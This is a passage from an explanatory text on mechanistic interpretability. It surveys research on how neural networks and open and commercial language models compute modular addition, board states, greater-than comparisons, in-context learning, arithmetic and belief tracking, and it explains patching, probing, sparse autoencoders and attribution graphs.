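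Their interventions are stronger evidence. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the penalty rose significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the penalty by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation had slightly hurt its performance. Replacing the 433 neurons with the formulas that approximate them raised the penalty by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they blocked the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the cosines and sines of the sum, the penalty rose from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

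These results show that the network depends almost entirely on the rotation scheme, but they do not explain how the MLP carries out its part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. A neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, whereas the trigonometric identities require multiplication.

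Yip and colleagues answered this question for a variant of the network with fixed attention, in which the MLP has to double an angle. They found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral. The exact value of the integral is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), the score the network needs, and the approximation improves as neurons are added. They confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers and used it to prove limits on the MLP's error without running it on every input. Explaining this one layer of a network that adds numbers below 113 took almost two years and a separate paper.

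### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to saved copies of the network and see when it had started to use them. They measured how well each copy did with only these frequencies and how much it suffered on the training pairs without them. Training fell into three phases:

| Passes over the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. |
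| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely more and more on the five frequencies, while its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs shot up. |

After 9,000 passes, the network failed on new sums although most of the general procedure was already in place. A behavioural test would have found only memorisation. This is a clear gap between competence and performance, and here the researchers could measure the hidden competence directly. However, they could not have predicted when performance on new sums would jump, because they had no theory of how complete the circuit had to be. They also had to examine the finished network to learn which frequencies to look for.

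The phases suggest part of the reason networks learn the rotation circuit. The circuit answers all the training pairs with smaller weights than a memorised list needs, so weight decay favours it once it exists. Why it arises in the first place is harder to explain. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every neuron in a two-layer network begins with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron responds to it alone. The random starting values therefore determine which frequencies a network ends up with. Single neurons give noisy answers, but their errors cancel when the network combines the outputs of enough of them.

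*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training finds waves. Training need not find them just because they can represent modular addition, and an analysis that breaks the weights down into waves from the start already assumes that waves matter. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. Researchers were still working on the mechanism's origin in October 2026, even though the mechanism is better understood here than in any LLM.

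### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether every network that learns modular addition uses this rotation method, which they called the Clock. They compared two transformers that add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had its attention fixed so that the heads always gave both numbers the same weight. The Clock requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, and fixed attention cannot help with that.

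The network with fixed attention also places the numbers on circles, but according to Zhong and colleagues it then takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees from the centre, and the midpoint between 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. These lines cut the disc into slices, so the researchers called the method the Pizza.

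Its weakness is numbers that face each other. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0. The formulas for the two methods express the difference, with w for the angle between neighbouring numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The outputs of the network with fixed attention depended on the difference between the numbers in this way. After the researchers reduced its representation of the numbers to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. This network answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that face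 each other on one circle are closer together on another. The ordinary transformer answered all pairs correctly with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings in between and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock as they allowed attention to vary more. But Pizza and Clock account for only a minority of the networks they trained. The numbers were placed on circles in 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and in about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. In others the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks for later work.

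### One scheme or several

The Clock and the Pizza became the standard example of networks that behave the same but use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, where they regard both as versions of a single scheme related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10, because several numbers fit each remainder but only one fits both. Similarly, the neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to an approximate set of candidates, and a handful of frequencies together single out one. The number of frequencies the scheme needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and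 networks without attention.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits may differ, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later denied even this difference in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined at least 703 trained networks and two that Zhong's team had published, one of each type. In both types, the inputs to the MLP formed the disc of midpoints that was thought to be unique to the Pizza. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

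The two papers share several authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. Yip and colleagues provide some outside support. They accept the Pizza account but were puzzled that the outputs of supposed Pizza networks came closer to the Clock formula. They found that these networks make up for the weak pairs with additional waves at twice each main frequency.

Part of the disagreement is about how much detail the definition of an algorithm should include. All these networks combine waves of several frequencies, so they share an algorithm if it is defined loosely, but may not if it is defined strictly. But Moisescu-Pareja and Zhong also disagree about whether the ordinary transformer computes midpoints, which is a question of fact, so they cannot both be right. Either way, equal scores do not show that two networks use the same method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found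 that a network that receives its two numbers side by side, instead of added together, represents them in a shape with more dimensions than the disc.

### A board that nobody showed the network

Modular addition has a compact rule, and the network is given the answer to every training question. Text prediction is different, because a text seldom states the whole situation it describes. Experiments with the board game Othello are closer to text prediction. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current board, which a list of moves does not show.

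In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The next move it rated most likely was almost always legal. This was also true of a copy trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorised games.

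Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen piece of information from a model's activations. Experimenters run the network on many games, record its activations after each move and label them with the true state of a square (black, white or empty). They then train the probe to predict these labels and test it on games it was not trained on. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, did poorly on Othello-GPT. Non-linear probes, themselves small neural networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

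An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. But a non-linear probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, and even if the network does represent the board, it might not use it. Probes on an untrained network did far worse, which partly answers the first doubt. To address the second, Li and colleagues changed the activations during a game until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. The network's choice of moves evidently depended on the representation the probe had found.

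In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the network's activations can identify black at every turn. Linear probes worked very well with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", which showed that the network encodes the board in a simple form. The first researchers had missed it because they used the labels "black" and "white".

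*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an online report, presented evidence that the network updates the board using many local rules rather than one general rule. For example, a neuron may respond when a disc has just landed on a certain square and its neighbours have certain colours, and mark one particular disc as flipped. A board of 64 squares has a limited number of such situations, so a large collection of these rules can cover nearly all of them. Othello-GPT may therefore represent the board accurately without having a compact procedure like the one for modular addition.

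### Near-perfect predictions from incoherent models

If a network tracks a situation through many separate rules, the rules may contradict each other in cases that ordinary tests don't cover. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised tests for such contradictions. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns, and the trained networks nearly always proposed possible turns. This is weak evidence that the networks had learned a map, because many junctions allow the same turns and a network can propose a possible one without tracking exactly where the taxi is.

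Their tests compare pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same junction, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the predictions, it contained streets that could not physically exist. The predictions also got worse when the researchers forced detours, so the incoherence matters in practice.

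Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello. A network trained on random legal games did well, but one trained on real championship games did not, although both nearly always proposed legal moves. This is probably because good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain far less information about the rules. Whether training produces a coherent model therefore seems to depend heavily on how varied the data is.

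In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network carries a law over to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A system that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have been able to do this easily, but the forces the network predicted followed formulas that made no physical sense and differed between sets of solar systems. This test is stricter than the one with taxi routes. The network might still contain something like the law in a form that a little extra training does not use, so the failure is better evidence about what the network can transfer than about everything it represents.

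### From toy networks to language models

The network that adds modulo 113 shows that training on examples can produce more than stored answers and shallow correlations. It saw 30% of the sums and learned a procedure that works for practically all of them. Researchers have identified the parts of that procedure, and performance collapsed when they removed them. Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict sequences can also learn to represent the situation behind them and use that representation. These examples don't establish how often training an LLM has such results, and the taxi routes and the orbits show that excellent predictions do not guarantee them.

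The conditions were also unusually favourable. Nanda and colleagues' main network has one layer and performs one task with one circuit, while LLMs have many circuits and perform harder tasks. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check their formula against all of them. It was trained on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times under strong weight decay, whereas nobody trains an LLM that way on its whole training text. Nanda and colleagues also stress that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this particular task.

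More importantly, the researchers knew what a correct solution would look like. Mathematicians have long used waves and circles to describe modular arithmetic, so they could recognise periodic weights as part of a method. Researchers could train probes on Othello-GPT because the rules of the game gave them the true board after every move, and even then they began with the wrong labels. When an LLM summarises a contract or proposes a proof, nobody has a list of the quantities its activations should contain. Even ordinary addition differs from the toy version, since an LLM receives numbers of any length, sometimes split into several tokens, and has to carry digits. Only experiments on an LLM can show whether it adds numbers with anything like a clock.

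## Experiments inside open language models

Nanda and colleagues checked every possible input to the network that adds modulo 113, but an LLM accepts far too many inputs for that. Researchers instead choose one narrow task that a model does well, such as completing a date or adding two numbers, and look for the components responsible. This work requires open models, and the studies below concern abilities that such models picked up during general training.

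### Activation patching

The most common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used a version of it on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers and 117 million weights. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model assigns most of its probability to numbers above 32, which are sensible continuations.

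A patching experiment on this sentence has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the probability of each continuation.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, here a war that began in 1701, and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, such as a single attention head, with its output from the second run. The later layers then work from the altered state.
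4. Compare the new probabilities with those from the first step.

If the component plays no part in choosing the year, the probabilities stay the same. If it normally favours numbers above the start year, it now favours numbers above 1, such as 15, so GPT-2 is more likely to predict that the war ended in a year before it started.

Researchers could also set the component's output to zero. But the component may never produce zero in ordinary use, and the rest of the network might then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Taking the replacement output from a second prompt avoids this problem, but the choice of prompt determines what the experiment can detect. The two sentences about the war share their grammar, their noun and their century, so this experiment cannot find the components that handle these shared features.

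A patched component affects everything after it, so its direct effect is hard to isolate. Hanna and his co-authors therefore used path patching, which sends the altered output only along a chosen route. They could, for example, change what one MLP contributes directly to the answer while the next MLP still received the original signal.

### The greater-than circuit

To measure success, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the valid end years and subtracted those of the invalid ones. For a start year s, and with p(y) for the probability of the two-digit continuation y, this is

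score = Σ p(y) for y > s − Σ p(y) for y ≤ s.

GPT-2 scored 81.7% on average on 10,000 sentences about topics such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages, where a model that always chose a valid year would score 100%. The probability it assigned to each year rose sharply just after the start year and fell again 15 to 20 years later, probably because the wars and dynasties in its training text seldom lasted longer.

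Path patching identified a circuit of seven of the model's 144 attention heads and the last four of its 12 MLPs. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. To see what each component contributed, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for tokens as if that output were the model's final state. For a war that began in 1732, the output of these heads gave "32" the highest score. The last three MLPs raised the scores of numbers above 32, while the first of the four mainly supplied information to the others.

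Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the start years to end in 01 in the sentences given to the rest of GPT-2. The model still scored 72.7%, about 89% of its original score, even though most of the network was receiving the wrong year. When they gave only the circuit the wrong year, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 mostly predicted impossible dates.

The explanation is less complete inside the MLPs. No single neuron can compare two numbers, because a neuron can only scale a fixed pattern of changes to the model's output, while the valid end years depend on the start year. The combined contributions of the ten most important neurons in one MLP produce a rough version of the comparison. The activations that enter the MLPs also arrange the start years in order along a curve, but removing the directions that form this curve barely reduced GPT-2's performance. An orderly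 pattern in the activations is therefore weak evidence about how a model computes its answer.

The circuit also works on sentences other than those used to find it. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences in which something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on sentences about the price range of luxury goods. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, which increased to 90.3% when the researchers added one more MLP and two heads.

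These results rule out that GPT-2 has merely memorised whole sentences about particular wars. But the MLPs might still contain a memorised list of which two-digit numbers are larger than which, and the heads might only look up the right entry. Hanna and his co-authors place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general grasp of numbers. This seems right, since the experiments do not show which of the two is happening inside the MLPs.

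### Induction heads

GPT-3 learned to solve word puzzles from the examples in its prompt. The first detailed proposal for how transformers do this kind of in-context learning was based on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If the tokens A B appeared earlier and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Kowalski Bridge" and "Kowalski" comes up again later. At "Bridge", the earlier head has recorded that the previous token was "Kowalski". At the second "Kowalski", the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Bridge" more probable as the next token. The rule does not depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can detect induction heads with a string of 50 random tokens repeated once, which no model can have memorised.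 At each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads do much more than copy names. In transformers with two or three layers and no MLPs, these heads appeared abruptly during training, just when the models became better at using earlier text. A model that learns from what it has read should predict later tokens better, so the researchers measured this improvement by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Removing the induction heads reduced the model's advantage at the later token.

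The evidence for large models was less direct. MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse, so the researchers had to identify induction heads by their copying behaviour. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes the theory as comprehensive for transformers with two attention layers, but notes that it leaves out MLPs and needs further experiments in which researchers remove heads.

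### Function vectors

Copying explains less about tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the model has to produce "Lima", which is not in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task.

To find them, the researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in new prompts, pairing France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Finally, they insert the average output and see whether the correct answer becomes more probable:

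score(head) = p(correct answer, with the head's average output inserted) − p(correct answer, without it).

The function vector is the sum of the best heads' average outputs. When researchers add it to the activations of a model given only shuffled examples, the model usually performs the task. The vector is the same for every country, so it can specify that the task is to name capitals but cannot contain the answer "Lima". The function vector does not explain how the model retrieves that answer.

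In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, only some function-vector heads also behave like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked all the heads on a measure of each kind and compared the top 2% from each ranking. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15%. But the best function-vector heads also ranked high on the induction measure, usually around the top 5 to 10%, so removing one kind can easily damage the other.

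To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while leaving the best function-vector heads in place, and then did the opposite. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it considerably, even with the induction heads still in place. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

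Olsson's team had also used a different measure, the gap in a model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In most of the larger models, induction heads affected this gap more than function-vector heads did, while few-shot accuracy depended on the function-vector heads. A model can evidently be good at using earlier text in general without being equally good at inferring a task from examples. The results looked more contradictory than they were because both groups called their measure in-context learning.

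Induction heads may still help explain how the ability arises. Yin and Steinhardt examined copies of seven Pythia models saved during training, which ran for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, when accuracy on the tasks also began to improve, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as induction heads, but none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more effective one. The order of events alone can't confirm this. A better test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop, which they leave to future work.

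### Two accounts of arithmetic

Two groups have asked how open models do arithmetic and given answers that sound incompatible. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a version of the Clock, the method of adding numbers as angles. They studied almost the same models:

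| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Problems | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Mainly addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Most detailed analysis | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Share explained | The circuit of heads and MLPs preserves 96% of performance | Formulas for the key neurons give about 75% of the performance of the real activations |

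Both groups used activation patching and broadly agree on how the computation proceeds. A few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers compute the answer.

Nikankin and his co-authors then examined single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make the answers that fit it more likely. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each rule fits many answers, but these sets of answers overlap at 158. The researchers defined several types of rule and assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one.

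To test this account, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the corresponding rule applies, and by less on other problems. One would expect a partial drop if several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons.

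Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent numbers. Their formula describes each number a by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first value grows steadily with the number. The others give its position on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the position on each circle repeats whenever the number increases by that circle's period. Together they form a generalised helix, a spiral that turns at several rates. These periods clearly suit decimal numbers, whereas the frequencies used by the small network that adds modulo 113 depended on its random starting values. For 48 plus 76, the circle with period 10 can give the last digit, 4, and the circle with period 100 can give the last two digits, 24. The steadily growing value can then distinguish 124 from 24.

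"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum and then replacing that number's activation. Inserting the real activation from the original sum raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Inserting the activation predicted by the nine-value formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size and 3.09 for a formula built from powers of the number. The nine-value formula therefore captures most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses to add, and more than either alternative.

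Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and the later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the earlier MLPs use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they could not find this computation in the model. Like Nanda and colleagues' first account of modular addition, their account describes the input and output of the crucial step better than the step itself.

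The two descriptions are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron whose activity follows a wave that repeats every 10 units of the sum is most active when the sum ends in a particular digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading the helix, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but think they are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

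The two accounts still differ on how organised the computation is. In the bag of heuristics, independent rules make various answers more likely without needing a representation of the whole sum, whereas in the Clock the model builds one before choosing an answer. The patching results for the sum's helix support the Clock here, at least for small additions in GPT-J. But Nikankin's team covered four operations, and the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The bag of heuristics is therefore the better supported description of arithmetic as a whole, although it is less specific because it covers so many kinds of rule.

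Neither group found the carrying procedure that children learn, but both chose problems in which every number was a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. The same study describes work by Wen and colleagues on additions of about ten digits, where models are often off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a boundary between digits. Carrying may therefore matter more for long numbers than the experiments on short ones suggest.

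*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months, complicates the comparison with the small networks. To find the time five hours after nine o'clock, Llama adds in base 10 to get 14, then converts the result to 2, rather than adding directly on a 12-hour circle as the small networks do. It reuses the same addition mechanism for days and months, including a set of 28 neurons that write waves of different periods. This is some of the best evidence that a model has a general component for addition, although other models may not work the same way.

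*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared number representations across models and found waves in all of them. Only certain combinations of data, architecture, tokens and training method also produced representations in which a linear probe can tell groups of numbers apart. Finding waves in a new model therefore does not show that it adds like GPT-J.

### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Ullman wanted to know what algorithm produces a model's answers to false-belief tests. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for such an algorithm in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They wrote simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob and Carla can't see each other,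 the right answer for what Bob believes Carla's container holds is "unknown".

The researchers found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. It then retrieves information by what they call a lookback. One copy of a marker sits next to information that the model may need later, and another copy arrives at the position where the model has to answer. Attention matches the two copies and brings the information forward. For a question about Carla and her container, this happens twice:

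1. At the word "coffee", the model has stored the markers for the second character and the second container along with the marker for the second drink. The question supplies the first two markers, and the match retrieves the third.
2. The marker for the second drink then leads back to the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from a patching experiment with an unusual prediction. In the original story, the answer was "coffee", the second drink. The researchers wrote another story with new drinks and the characters and containers in the opposite order, so that the answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the last position from the new story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story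 but the wrong answer to both questions. At that stage, the activation evidently carried the instruction to fetch the first drink but not yet the drink's name. A loose association between characters and drinks would not easily explain this result.

Adding a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" triggers a third lookback, which lets the model use Carla's information to answer a question about Bob. The researchers found which layers carry out this step but could not determine exactly what information it retrieves, because stories with only two characters leave several possibilities open.

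Prakash and his co-authors also report results for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and for BigToM, a set of stories from other researchers. But their own stories are simpler than Ullman's. The containers are opaque and the text states who can see whom, so the model does not have to make the inference GPT-4 missed in the stories about Anna. The lookbacks explain how a model keeps track of who knows what once it has this information, but they may not help when it lacks it.

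In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) extended this work to cases where a belief differs from the facts. They told three open models with about 7 billion weights that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The models answered "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup itself. The researchers then looked for a small part of the activation that determines the colour. When they replaced it with the same part from a prompt in which Anna believes the cup is red, the model said she thinks it is red.

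This part of the activation controlled answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about beliefs, so it is not reserved for beliefs. A different part, at the end of the question, determined which of the two colours the model reported. Swapping that part between a question about belief and one about reality made the model switch to the other colour in its own prompt, not to a colour from the other prompt. Models therefore seem to store what Anna believes the same way as any other stated fact, and to separate belief from reality only when they answer.

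Steele and colleagues varied the order of the clauses so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. In a related task, a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on the order, so it was partly relying on what came last. The larger models did well in either order. The researchers acknowledge that they used only a few sentence templates and did not test whether models can predict people's actions from their beliefs.

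Their method also searches for the part of the activation that best produces the desired change, and it might find one that the model does not ordinarily use. In another experiment, they removed, during normal runs, the parts that select between belief and reality, and the results indicated that the models do rely on those parts.

### From a set of prompts to an ability

Patching shows that a component affects the answers on the prompts researchers tested. The patching experiments on arithmetic and on Bob and Carla used only prompts that the models had answered correctly, which reduces noise but limits the conclusions to successes. For example, GPT-J gets almost a fifth of additions below 100 wrong, and the patching experiments on the Clock excluded these. Nikankin and colleagues did examine some of Llama3-8B's failures separately. They expected fewer heuristics to apply to those problems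 but found that more did, and that the heuristics together gave the right answer too little support.

The figures for how much a circuit explains also depend on what the researchers measured and what they counted as the explanation. The greater-than circuit recovered about 89% of a difference in probabilities, and the arithmetic circuit preserved 96% of a score based on the correct answer. Both circuits consisted of the model's own heads and MLPs, which can work without anyone understanding what happens inside them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% is lower, but they replaced the neurons' inputs with formulas, which is a much harder test of whether a description is right.

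A larger model may need a new explanation even for the same task, as the declining importance of induction heads shows. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, although Prakash's team reached 405 billion. Even in one small model, a single ability, such as comparing numbers, can depend on several circuits. GPT-2 relied on other heads and MLPs to complete "1732 is smaller than 17" and failed to produce a larger number, although the greater-than circuit could have done so. When given the year a war ended and asked when it had started, GPT-2 used the greater-than circuit and wrongly put the start after the end. To explain how well GPT-2 handles dates, researchers would also have to find out what makes it use one circuit rather than another.

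## Tracing single answers in commercial chatbots

Researchers need a rough idea of what they are looking for to set up a patching experiment, because they have to write a second prompt that differs in the right respect. Tracing instead starts from one answer and follows the computation back to the words of the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic have traced answers from Claude, the company's commercial chatbot, in some detail. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the same models.

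### From neurons to features

Single neurons are poor units for tracing because most respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others, where the two numbers are the activations of the two neurons:

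A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now responds to all three concepts, and a negative value could mean either B or C. Later layers can still recover each concept by measuring how far the activation points in that concept's direction. If only A is present, the measurement is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative values to zero removes B and C. If A and B are both present, each measures only 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. This is usually true of text, since a sentence about bridges is rarely also about tax law and tennis.

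A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to find such directions. It approximates each activation h by a sum

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, the d's are fixed directions and the f's, which are never negative, give the strength of each direction in this activation. There are usually many more directions than neurons. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total of the strengths, so for any one token nearly all the strengths end up at zero. Researchers call the directions features. They label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and working out what these have in common. According to Barez and colleagues, the method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of weights.

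A feature's label is only a hypothesis, since the feature might be active on texts about a subject without affecting what the model writes. Researchers test the label by steering, which means raising or lowering the feature while the model runs. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

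This shows that the feature can influence what Claude writes, but such an extreme setting does not show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco. Some researchers also doubt that autoencoders find a model's real units. Even a complete list of active features would leave out how one feature leads to another.

### How an attribution graph is made

Attribution graphs are meant to supply these connections. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fast model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They proceeded in five steps:

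1. They trained a more readable replacement model, in which 30 million features do the work of Claude's MLPs. The attention heads stayed as they were.
2. They ran Claude on a single prompt and copied its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. They also added correction terms to cover the difference between the replacement and Claude on this prompt. The corrections have no interpretation.
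3. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt and the corrections. The researchers started from the token Claude produced and followed the contributions backwards.
4. They removed everything that contributed little and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or exchanged groups of features in Claude and checked whether its answers changed as the graph predicted.

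The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which might arrive at the same token in a different way.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude correctly continued "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

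In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make Claude name a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so Claude appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

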